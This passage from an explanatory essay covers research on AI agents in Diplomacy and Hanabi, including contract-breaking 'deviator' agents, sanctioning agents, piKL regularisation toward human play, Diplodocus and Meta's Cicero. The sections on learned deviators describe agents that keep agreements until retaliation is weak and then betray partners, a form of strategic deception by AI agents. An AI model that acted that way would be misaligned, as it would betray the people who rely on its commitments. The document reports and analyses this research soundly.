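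A player's last move would be more informative. If someone gives up supply centres to hurt a betrayer when the game is certain to end, deterrence within that game can't explain it. The random ending meant that players in this tournament could never be certain a turn was the last, though sacrificing supply centres to attack a betrayer late in the game would still have been suggestive.

### Agents that make and break agreements

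Researchers can use artificial agents to measure what retaliation achieves as a strategy, because they can program the motive. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) did this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, with agents that agreed on moves in Diplomacy. They took agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained, first on human games and then by reinforcement learning, froze their networks, and added separate procedures for negotiating.

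The agents negotiated with formal contracts instead of conversation. A contract between two players limits what each may do on the next turn. For example, one player might promise to move an army from Piedmont to Marseilles and keep another out of Burgundy, in return for the other player's promise to move a unit from Brest to Gascony.

Kramár and colleagues tested two kinds of contract. In one, the peace contract, two players promise not to move into provinces the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. An agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract, estimates its chance of winning each way, and proposes peace if the contract would improve its chances. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it.

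The other kind specifies every order that both players will give. Each agent can propose one such contract to every other player, then choose a single contract from all those it has made or received. An agreement normally requires both players to choose the same contract, so an agent that proposes lopsided terms is likely to lose its partner to someone else. To find terms that both might choose, the agents look for a contract that maximises

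$$(d_1-d_1^0)(d_2-d_2^0)$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two players' estimated chances of winning under the contract, and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it. The contract must raise both players' chances. This rule is called the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises these chances to 16% and 12% scores 6 × 2 = 12, while one that raises both to 14% scores 4 × 4 = 16, so the more even deal scores higher. The agents' balanced terms therefore come from a formula the researchers chose, not from a norm the agents learned.

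When the software enforced contracts, negotiation helped a great deal. Agents that could make peace contracts won up to 56% more often than agents that could not communicate, and those that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often. The advantage grew as more of the seven players could negotiate.

The researchers then allowed agents to break their contracts. Simple deviators signed contracts and then chose their moves as if they hadn't. DeepMind (2022), where most of the researchers worked, describes these agents as "forgetting" their agreements. Conditional deviators assumed that their partner would keep the contract, compared their best move that honoured it with their best move overall, and broke it if doing so looked better. Against agents that always kept their word, conditional deviators won two or three times as often.

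### What punishment changed

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences against agents that broke contracts. One type of defending agent refused to make any more contracts with a player that had broken one. This greatly reduced the advantage those agents had gained from breaking contracts, and sometimes eliminated it.

The other type, called a sanctioning agent, tried to hurt the player that had betrayed it. For the rest of the game, it chose moves to maximise

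$$V_i-\alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ is its own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ is the deviator's. The researchers set α to 1, so lowering the deviator's chances by one percentage point was worth as much as raising its own by one point. Suppose one move would give the sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another would give them 17% and 15%. The agent picks the second move, because 17 − 15 is greater than 20 − 30. It gives up 3 points of its own chances to take 15 from the deviator, which is costly punishment in the plainest sense.

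Sanctions worked better than refusing to negotiate. In games with more sanctioning agents than conditional deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioning agent. The sanctioning agents also kept the benefits of cooperation, because they behaved like ordinary negotiators until someone broke a contract with them.

A conditional deviator is easy to deter, since it breaks a contract for even a slight gain and so provokes retaliation early. The researchers therefore built a "learned deviator" that kept all its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. The researchers tried many combinations of these two thresholds, running more than 40,000 games for each, with one deviator against six sanctioning agents.

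| Result for the best learned deviator | Peace contracts | Contracts on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in win rate over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The 1.7% advantage is relative. If every game had a winner, the agent with that advantage would win about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.25% for each sanctioning agent. Betrayal had earlier doubled or tripled an agent's win rate, but now it added almost nothing.

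These agents kept nearly all their promises without valuing honesty. The threat of punishment made betrayal disadvantageous for most of the game, and the learned deviator broke its promises when that threat became weak enough. Kramár and colleagues point out that human Diplomacy players also sometimes keep their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggest that this similarity may come from the game's design, which rewards betraying someone who can no longer respond. Similar behaviour in people and agents is therefore weak evidence of similar motives.

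### Would agents learn to punish?

The researchers programmed the sanctioning agents to punish deviators, so the agents did not learn this behavior. The researchers also set the strength of the punishment and had the agents continue it until the end of the game. An agent trained only for its own reward might stop punishing, because punishing a deviator means passing up better moves.

Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is close to an equilibrium but not at one. When many players break their agreements, sanctions become a greater burden on the agents that impose them, and an agent may do better by leaving the punishment to others. It might also start breaking contracts itself. Cooperation can be fully stable in simple games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that playing many games with the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, might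 help in Diplomacy too.

Retaliation can protect a whole group from betrayal even if it is slightly worse for the individual who retaliates, which bears on the expert's remark about vindictiveness. A willingness to get even might therefore help human Diplomacy players as a group, even when retaliating is not the best move by a calculation like DORA's. An expert could be right both that revenge has strategic value and that a human player who takes it has failed to choose the best move.

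The experiments give much less evidence about how people would treat these agents. All seven players were artificial, and after the initial training on human games, nothing kept their play close to human play. Betrayals of the contracts were also unmistakable, because the software could check each move against a list of permitted ones. A person playing no-press Diplomacy has to judge whether a neighbour has broken an understanding or never knew there was one. People may also forgive a betrayal, or react more strongly than a setting of α = 1 implies.

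The sanctioning agents also punish only broken agreements. If another player proposes terms that favour itself, the agents can decline, but they don't try to make that player lose. A person who rejects 1 point out of 10 in the ultimatum game punishes the proposer for the offer, although nobody has broken a promise.

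## How does a penalty for departing from human play work, and did it help?

In Diplomacy, an agent that started self-play from a clone of human play still drifted away from it during training. Researchers at Meta therefore kept the clone throughout training and subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward when its play departed from the clone's. Two agents trained this way, both called Diplodocus, played against humans and scored almost twice what an equal split among the players would give. It is hard to tell how much the penalty contributed, because a simpler agent that had practised against clones of human play scored nearly as well.

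### Reward minus a penalty

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced the method, which they call piKL. Each player chooses a policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau)$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the expected reward of action *a*, given how the other players act. The anchor policy τ is the behaviourally cloned human policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

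The best policy has a simple form. If a player has already found it, moving a little probability from one action to another can't bring any gain, so every action must be worth the same at the margin once the penalty is included. Apart from a constant that is the same for all actions, that marginal value is $Q(a) - \lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$. Setting it equal to some number *c* and solving for π(*a*) gives

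$$\pi(a) = \tau(a)\,e^{(Q(a)-c)/\lambda} \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's expected reward. A smaller λ makes that factor grow faster. The number *c* only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people in some position support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack it 10% of the time. Supporting has an expected score of 0.3 and attacking 0.5. Only the 0.2 difference between these scores matters, so we can give supporting a weight of 0.9 and attacking a weight of $0.1 \times e^{0.2/\lambda}$.

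| λ | Weight of supporting | Weight of attacking | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 48.5 million | Nearly 100% |

With λ at 1, the agent plays almost as people do. With λ at 0.01, it practically always attacks, although people seldom would.

The same λ can keep an agent close to human play in one game but not in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both the rewards and λ by 25 would leave the policy unchanged. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so the useful values of λ are small fractions. For Hanabi, where a perfect game is worth 25 points, Jacob and colleagues used values from 0.5 upwards.

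### Several players at once

The formula assumes $Q(a)$ is known, but in Diplomacy an action's value depends on what the other six players choose at the same time. piKL handles this over repeated rounds, as regret matching does in DORA and SearchBot, using an adapted version of a similar algorithm called hedge.

In each round, the program draws an action for every player from that player's current policy. It then works out what each of a player's candidate actions would have earned against the other players' draws and updates a running average, $Q(a)$. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the player's next policy is

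$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right)$$

The number κ shrinks each round and keeps the policy from reacting too strongly to the first few draws. Once κ is much smaller than λ, the expression reduces to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. In their Diplomacy experiments, Jacob and colleagues gave each player up to 30 candidate actions, ran 512 rounds per turn and had the agent play the average of its policies over all rounds.

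They also prove that, in the long run, this average's KL divergence from the anchor policy is at most $D/\lambda$, where *D* is the largest possible reward. For a Diplomacy score, *D* is 1, so the limit is 10 when λ is 0.1. This limit is loose, since an agent that always took an action people take once in 22,000 times would have a divergence of 10. In practice, agents stay much closer to the anchor policy because a single turn rarely decides the whole score.

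For two-player zero-sum games, a second proof shows that a small λ also keeps the result close to an ordinary equilibrium. There is no such proof for seven-player games like Diplomacy, so only experiments can show whether the penalty helps there.

### Tests in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues began with chess and Go, where they didn't need a new algorithm. Monte Carlo tree search, the standard planning method for these games, tries out possible continuations and spends more time on moves that a policy network considers likely. Earlier research had shown that this search roughly maximises reward minus a KL penalty, with the two distributions in the divergence swapped. If the policy network is a human clone, it therefore serves as the anchor policy, and a search setting controls how strongly it influences the choice of moves.

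For chess, they used Maia, an existing clone trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess. For Go, they trained a clone on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each program's top move matched the human's, and how often the program with search beat the clone without it.

| Clone's influence on the search | Chess moves predicted | Chess games won | Go moves predicted | Go games won |
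|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone, no search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 (strongest) | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 (weakest) | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

For most of these settings, the program became both stronger and better at predicting people. A likely reason is that a clone doesn't look ahead as people do, so adding some planning corrects mistakes that people would avoid. Prediction improved more in slower games, where people have more time to think. In chess, the gain rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to 2.2 points in the slowest games tested, though the second figure is less certain. When the clone had too little influence, the program kept getting stronger but began to find moves that people would not.

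In no-press Diplomacy, the researchers compared piKL with HedgeBot, a planner that uses the same human clone to suggest actions but has no penalty. In separate games, they placed one copy of each planner among six clones.

| λ | Planner's score among six clones |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty (HedgeBot) | 46.5% |

With λ at 0.1, the planner predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and still scored well above an equal share. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 6 points more than HedgeBot and predicted human orders about 6 points better than planners without a penalty. No setting clearly beat the clone at prediction, unlike in chess and Go.

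A mild penalty therefore seems to improve the score as well as the resemblance to people, but the improvement is modest. Each score has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, and 0.001 was the best of five values tried. In games among a mixed pool of bots, the same planner averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for a similar planner that had no penalty and used regret matching, a gap that could easily be chance. All the opponents in these experiments were programs, and the planner relied on what its networks had learned from human games, without self-play training.

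### How Diplodocus models other players

A single λ describes seven people poorly, because a beginner may copy familiar moves while an expert looks for better ones, and the same person may do both in one game. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had each modelled player draw a λ at random from a list in every round of planning and follow the policy for that value. One can think of each λ as a type of player, from conventional to ruthless.

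In its test games, Diplodocus drew λ from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, each equally likely. Suppose again that people support 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, but that attacking is now worth only 0.01 more. The modelled player attacks with a probability of about 11% when λ is 0.1, 23% when it is 0.01, and nearly 100% for the two smallest values, which averages to about 59%. A clone would predict 10%, and a planner without a penalty would predict an attack almost every time.

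After the first turn, Diplodocus always chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001 rather than drawing λ from this list, so in the example it would attack. The other players don't know this, so the calculation has them respond to an opponent whose λ could be any of the four. On the first turn, the agent uses 0.01 for itself and larger values for everyone else, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones.

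### The same penalty inside self-play

Jacob and colleagues had left open how their method would combine with reinforcement learning. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced regret matching with that method in DORA's training procedure. Both networks started as imitations of human play, and the anchor policy stayed fixed throughout training. In the practice games, the program picked a random λ to decide each player's move, so the networks learned from conventional play, highly optimised play and the positions that result from mixing the two. The researchers no longer needed DORA's search for overlooked actions.

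The two versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of λ. Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 or 0.1. Both play with λ at 0.0001 after training, so the names refer only to training.

The fixed anchor policy addresses the problem of the two ways to take Munich. If people usually have France attack and Italy support, the penalty on every turn of every practice game discourages both players from using the opposite convention. The human-start agent had no such penalty during training.

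The penalty also changes what the value network learns. Diplodocus's network learns what a position is worth when fairly strong, fairly humanlike players make the remaining moves, whereas DORA's learned what it is worth when copies of one bot make them. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of a stalemate line, a defensive formation that holds only if the defenders play accurately. A clone of human play blunders too often to hold the line, so a value network trained on positions played out by clones would underrate it.

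### Where the penalty has its effect

The penalty hardly restricts Diplodocus's choice of move. At λ = 0.0001, the proven limit on the agent's divergence from the anchor policy is 10,000, which is too high to matter in practice. The penalty mainly affects play through the agent's predictions of other players and its learned value estimates.

An experiment by Bakhtin and colleagues fits this account. They compared planning with the range of λ values against planning with plain hedge, which has no penalty, for several sets of networks. The penalty greatly raised the score in a pool of bots for networks trained by self-play with the penalty, but made little or no difference for networks trained only on human games. The agent's own λ was close to zero under both kinds of planning, so most of the gain probably came from better predictions of the other players' moves.

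Human play still influences the agent's own moves somewhat. The agent chooses from up to 30 of the actions that its proposal network rates most likely, and that network has learned from the conventional types of player as well as the ruthless ones. A good reply to human-like play may also often be a move that people would make. But the agent will usually choose an unusual move if it is among the candidates and has even a slightly higher expected score than the others.

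In one of the paper's main results, Diplodocus-High's score against six HedgeBots rose during training while its accuracy at predicting human orders stayed high. The agents trained without a penalty did much worse on both measures. The accuracy figure covers only the proposal network, so the moves Diplodocus chooses after planning with λ at 0.0001 could be considerably less human-like.

### Results among bots and people

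Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents against other bots before testing them with people. They filled all seven seats at random from a pool of bots. Each score has a standard error of 1 point.

| Agent | Average score in the pool |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| Human-start agent, retrained | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| HedgeBot, retrained | 14% |
| DORA, retrained | 13% |

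BRBot is an approximate best response to cloned humans. In each of its training games, one player learned with no penalty for departing from human play, while the other six played as human clones. This is close to how Facebook trained its negotiators in 2017, and it carries the same risk that the agent learns to exploit the clones' weaknesses.

The comparison with the human-start agent is the best evidence that the penalty itself helped, because both agents started from the same kind of human data and used the same network design. However, the choice of opponents may have favoured Diplodocus. Five of the eight agents in the pool used the same kind of penalised planning, so its model of the other players was fairly accurate for many of them.

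Games against people were a more independent test. Diplodocus and BRBot played in the same 62-person tournament in which DORA averaged 13%. Each of the four bots played 50 of the tournament's 200 games.

| Participant | Average score | Elo rating | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-rated human | 25% ± 6% | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
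| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |

The margins are one standard error, and the ranks are again out of 43. (Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus, but one had played two games and the other only one.)

Both versions of Diplodocus scored far above an equal share of 14.3%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so a gap of that size would often appear between two equally good agents. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people. They point out that the order of the agents matches the results from the pool.

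All three bots that used human data did much better than DORA in the tournament, which is strong evidence that using human data in some form helps. The results are only weak evidence for the penalty itself, because the human-start agent, which would have been the most useful comparison, did not play against people.

The contractor that ran the tournament mistakenly ended roughly the first 80 games earlier than the rules specified. The researchers corrected the error when they found it. They don't report how it affected each bot's score, but the bots had trained for longer games.

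### Did the experts find Diplodocus cooperative?

The three experts who criticised DORA reviewed the other bots in the same blind test. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest bot and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version and how well either cooperates.

| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest bot | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
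| Most human-like | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Preferred partner | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| How well does Diplodocus-High cooperate? | Makes little effort | Very well in one game, picks fights in others | Well |
| How well does Diplodocus-Low cooperate? | Fairly well | Poorly | Well |
| How well does BRBot cooperate? | Signals far too much | Poorly | Poorly |

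Expert 1 would least have liked to work with Diplodocus-High, which seemed "very much in it for itself". Expert 2 was impressed that the bot let weak allies survive even when its adjacent units could easily have taken their centres. Expert 3 thought it formed alliances well, but found that it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined, and often tried to ally with a player who was attacking it.

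The experts were just as divided on Diplodocus-Low. Expert 3 praised its clear signals and accurate support orders, while Expert 2 thought many of its signals were meaningless and that it failed to give support when doing so would have helped. Expert 1 liked how it worked with others but noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning one before either side had benefited. One would expect this from an agent that can see earlier orders but calculates a new equilibrium each turn and isn't rewarded for standing by an ally.

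The experts may have disagreed partly because no two of them saw the same games. Together they saw 21 games per bot, which is not many for judging how an agent treats its allies.

The experts were more consistent about BRBot. Expert 1 described it as "hyperactively trying to coordinate", sending friendly signals to every power at once, which made them uninformative, and then attacking when it saw an opportunity. As Turkey, it supported other powers' moves into Armenia, on its own border, and they attacked it. Expert 3 also saw it issue orders that seemed to invite other players to take its supply centres. Such orders may have worked on the copies of itself it trained with, although Bakhtin and colleagues didn't test this.

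### The penalty in a cooperative game

Hanabi players share a score, so they have no conflict of interest. This makes it easier to see how the penalty affects coordination. Players use each other's hints to lay down cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, and three wrong plays reduce the score to zero.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in this game with pairs of programs. A planning player uses the human clone to predict its partner's actions and searches for the best action given that prediction. When only one player planned and the other followed the clone, the penalty hardly changed the average score, which was 22.78 points without it and 23.07 with λ at 0.5. When both planned, the average rose from 19.98 points without the penalty to 23.72 with it. Without a penalty, each player departs from the clone while still predicting that the other will follow it. The penalty keeps both players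 near the clone, so their predictions of each other stay roughly correct.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, extended the method and tested it with people. Their agent, piKL3, took three steps to build:

- The researchers trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. They then had it plan with various values of λ in 250,000 new games, and trained a second model to imitate the results. This gave them simulated partners of different skill levels, all better than the original clone.
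- They trained an agent to be a best response to these partners, with a small penalty for departing from the original clone. At λ = 0.1, an action that people take half the time loses about 0.07 points of estimated value, and one that they take once in a thousand times loses about 0.69. The penalty therefore decides mainly between actions of similar value.
- During games with people, the agent also plans ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Here the penalty keeps it close to the policy from the previous step instead of the human clone.

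For comparison, the researchers trained a best response to the original clone, without any penalty. It averaged 23.19 points with that clone.

They then recruited 56 people, from newcomers to experts. Each person played one game with each agent and one with an expert human they didn't know. The players could not discuss conventions beforehand or tell which partners were programs. The table gives average scores.

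| People tested | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The overall scores have standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the 0.45-point difference between the two agents is negligible. Hu and colleagues report that both agents outperformed the human experts, but each pairing played only one game, so that lead is also uncertain. The plain best response scored much lower with people than with its clone, and piKL3 did not clearly do better.

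In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response, and got perfect scores in 31.9% and 22.5% of games, respectively. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the difference in averages and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games, and call the results strongly suggestive.

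These p-values overstate the evidence. The published standard errors reproduce them only if the test counts just the differences in piKL3's favour. A test that allowed for either direction would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Each expert also played many games, so the results are not fully independent, and the experts knew which agent they were playing with. The researchers did not have the resources to test the three steps separately, so even a real advantage might come from the planning or the better partners rather than the penalty on the agent.

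The expert players in the first experiment still did best with other experts, by nearly 4 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that these players follow a few well-known sets of conventions shared in forums and discussion groups. They tend to play on sites other than BoardGameArena, the source of all the training data. If that is right, a larger penalty would not have helped piKL3 work with them, because it would have held the agent closer to the habits of a different group of players.

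## How did Cicero combine the penalty with conversation?

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays Diplomacy with private messages. It uses the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus, but its predictions about people also depend on what they have written to it.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain why they didn't rely on self-play alone. They write that in games involving cooperation, self-play may converge to a policy "incompatible with human norms and expectations", even with unlimited computing power. They cite the 2017 bargaining experiments and DORA's results among people. Conversation gives an agent many more chances to go wrong. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, and a single misunderstanding could ruin a joint attack.

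### Predicting what people will do

Meta AI's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, divides a turn into four steps. Cicero predicts everyone's moves, refines the predictions and forms a plan, drafts several messages, and filters them. It recalculates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would be better off ending. Cicero writes, "Do you want to call this fight off?" and offers to let England focus on Russia while France focuses on Italy. England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic.

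A behaviourally cloned model uses the board, recent orders and Cicero's own conversations to estimate how likely each player is to give each set of orders. These estimates are the anchor policy. A friendly reply from England makes a retreat more likely under this policy, and a hostile reply makes an attack more likely.

The clone is too easily misled to be used alone. In one test position, it gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the clone now gave an 85% probability to a convoy to Belgium. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that people usually send messages like this only after a real agreement, so the clone treats the message as evidence of one.

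Cicero therefore revises the clone's predictions with piKL, which balances how likely a human is to make a move and how much that move would benefit the player. If England promises to retreat but would gain a lot by attacking, piKL raises the predicted chance of an attack, without a separate lie detector. In the example, England would gain little by breaking its word, and Cicero predicts an 85% chance that it will retreat to the North Sea.

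Private conversations complicate this calculation. If Cicero and England agree on a retreat, Germany's predicted moves shouldn't depend on a deal Germany doesn't know about. Cicero therefore runs piKL separately with each of the other six players, for 256 rounds each, using only its conversation with that player. In each round, a network trained by self-play supplies moves for the other five players.

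The six separate predictions don't account for deals the other players have made with each other. To account for them, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and gives more weight to those whose moves fit together in ways the self-play network predicts are likely.

### Choosing a move and a proposal

Cicero then picks the move that does best against these predictions, with a mild preference for moves that fit the conversation. In the example, it pulls its fleet back to the North Atlantic, as agreed, and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

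Cicero also needs a plan for the player it is writing to. It considers orders that are at least a tenth as likely as that player's most likely orders, according to both piKL and a model of what people would discuss at that point. It then picks the ones that give Cicero the highest expected score. The other player's interests affect this choice only by changing which orders that player is likely to accept.

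The researchers call the two players' planned moves an "intent". An intent also covers the next few turns. To save time, Cicero plans those turns with a model that imitates human plans.

### Writing and filtering the message

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into a message. In another exchange in the paper, Cicero plays England and suggests to France that both their fleets try to enter the English Channel, so that neither gets in. France refuses because it needs its fleet elsewhere. Cicero then plans to move from London to the North Sea, and the model writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

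To see how much the intent helps, two expert players who also co-wrote the paper rated messages for 126 situations, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Information given to the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

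Even with the intent, about 7% of messages did not fit the plan, so Cicero passes its drafts through several filters:

- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as the wrong province or a reply that doesn't follow from the conversation. If any one of them objects strongly enough, Cicero discards the draft. They rejected 53% of drafts in the games against people.
- Another filter rejects a draft that would make Cicero's intended move seem less likely to a reader. In a validation set of 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of the 20 that contradicted their intents, but it also rejected 24% of the others.
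- A third filter estimates how each of eight drafts would change the recipient's behaviour. If the drafts differ enough in their effect on Cicero's expected score, it removes the worst three. This mainly prevents Cicero from revealing an attack to its target.
- Simpler rules block insults, exact repetitions, and claims about subjects such as the player's time zone or previous games.

The filters still miss some mistakes. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army to Venice. Cicero later told Italy that it was "not a fan" of the move, and Italy pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea.

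### How a reply changes the plan

Bakhtin and colleagues show how Cicero would respond if England had answered the peace offer differently. In one version, England refuses because it can't trust France not to attack. Cicero now predicts an English attack about 90% of the time, so it keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In another version, England agrees to leave the Channel, but only if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero calculates during planning that this would leave it too vulnerable, so it still pulls back its fleet but keeps the armies where they are. An agent that only imitated people might have accepted the whole proposal, because people often do at this point in a conversation.

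At the end of the turn, Cicero plays the last plan it calculated.

### How strongly each step follows human play

Cicero uses different values of λ for different calculations:

| Calculation | λ |
|---|---|
| Predicting other players | Six values from 0.001 to 0.3, each equally likely |
| Choosing Cicero's own move | 0.003 |
| Self-play training | 0.03 |

Each of the six values is about three times the previous one. As with Diplodocus, they represent different types of player, but Cicero assumes that players stick more closely to human habits. In the earlier example, where people attack 10% of the time and attacking is worth 0.01 more, the average attack probability is about 59% with Diplodocus's four values and about 39% with Cicero's six.

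Cicero adjusts these values during a game, multiplying each one by

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}+0.01^2}}{0.05}$$

where Var is the variance in the player's estimated score across 100 simulated continuations. If the standard deviation is 0.05, which is typical early in a game, λ hardly changes. If it is 0.10, λ roughly doubles. The researchers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to small differences in value when a position is uncertain. They also multiply the values by 10 on the first turn, to produce a more human variety of openings.

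For its own move, Cicero chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$u(a)+0.003\ln\tau(a)$$

where *u*(*a*) is the expected score and τ(*a*) is the action's probability under the anchor policy, given the conversation. If one move is ten times as likely as another, it gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero therefore prefers the more human move unless the other would raise its expected share of the score by more than 0.7 percentage points. This is a stronger pull than in Diplodocus, which used 0.0001 for its own moves, but it is still weak.

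The penalty matters most when the alternatives are equally good. In a December 2022 question-and-answer session on Reddit, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official, researcher Noam Brown explained that if Cicero is certain to lose whatever it does, it tries to play like a human, which may include retaliating against whoever attacked it. Such revenge doesn't worsen Cicero's result, so it isn't costly punishment.

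### Self-play without conversation

The networks that estimate the value of a position were trained through self-play. The copies of Cicero never exchanged messages during this training because simulating conversations in millions of practice turns would have taken too much computation.

They still had to learn how players who do talk would behave. Suppose France and Germany privately agree on an attack. Half the time France moves to the Ruhr with German support, and half the time it moves to Munich. A model that predicts each player separately would get each player's frequencies right, but its French move and German support would match only half the time, so it would underestimate what the two can achieve together.

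For this reason, the anchor policy in self-play covers all seven players' orders at once. It comes from human games in which people could talk, so it reflects the effects of their agreements even though it never sees the messages. For a combination of actions *a*, one per player, training moves the policy towards

$$p(a)\propto\tau(a)\exp\left(\sum_i\frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where τ(*a*) is the human probability of the whole combination and $Q_i(a_i)$ is the expected score of player *i*'s action. With 35 actions each, seven players have more than 60 billion combinations, so the program approximates the result from samples.

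This stage stays near human play partly because the anchor policy never changes, as in Diplodocus's training. The λ of 0.03 also means that a combination must offer a substantial gain to become much more common than it is among people. If it raises the sum of the players' expected action values by 0.03, its odds increase by a factor of about 2.7.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the resulting value network in games against six clones whose moves were coordinated as if they had talked. An agent using it scored 55%, compared with 47% for one whose network came from Diplodocus's training method. Among programs that planned their moves independently, the agent with Cicero's network scored 22% and the other scored 26%. Cicero's training seems to have taught it what to expect from players who make deals, and that knowledge is a disadvantage when the other players act independently.

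### Where human data enters

The researchers used records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages.

| Part of the system | What it learned from people |
|---|---|
| Anchor policy used in games | Which orders people give, given the board and their conversations |
| Anchor policy used in self-play | Which combinations of orders people give, without seeing messages |
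| Language model | How people write, first from internet text and then from Diplomacy messages |
| Model used to select and extend plans | Which plans people discuss at each point |
| Nonsense filters | How real messages differ from deliberately corrupted or machine-written ones |
| Message scheduler | When people write to each other |

Expert players also labelled messages as sensible or not so that the researchers could set the filters' thresholds. They wrote sample opening messages for the language model to imitate.

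The value network starts from a network based on human play, then learns from self-play and not directly from the results of human games. Its estimates still depend on the human data because the anchor policy influences every self-play game.

### Tying messages to moves

Cicero's main honesty rule is to give the language model the move Cicero currently intends to make. It doesn't choose a false plan to present to the other player.

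This only works if the language model has learned to describe the plan it receives, which is hard to learn from records of human games. The records contain players' messages and later orders, but a player may have lied in a message or changed plans after sending it. If the researchers had paired each message with the sender's eventual orders, "I'll support you" would sometimes have appeared next to an attack, and the model would have learned that such a message can accompany a planned attack.

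They instead labelled the messages with a second model that infers the plan behind each one. Before training it, they removed the 5% of turns that seemed most deceptive, judged by how likely another player would be to write something like "you lied to me last turn" on the next turn. To label a message, the model was given the conversation only up to that point, followed by two invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered the agreed orders.

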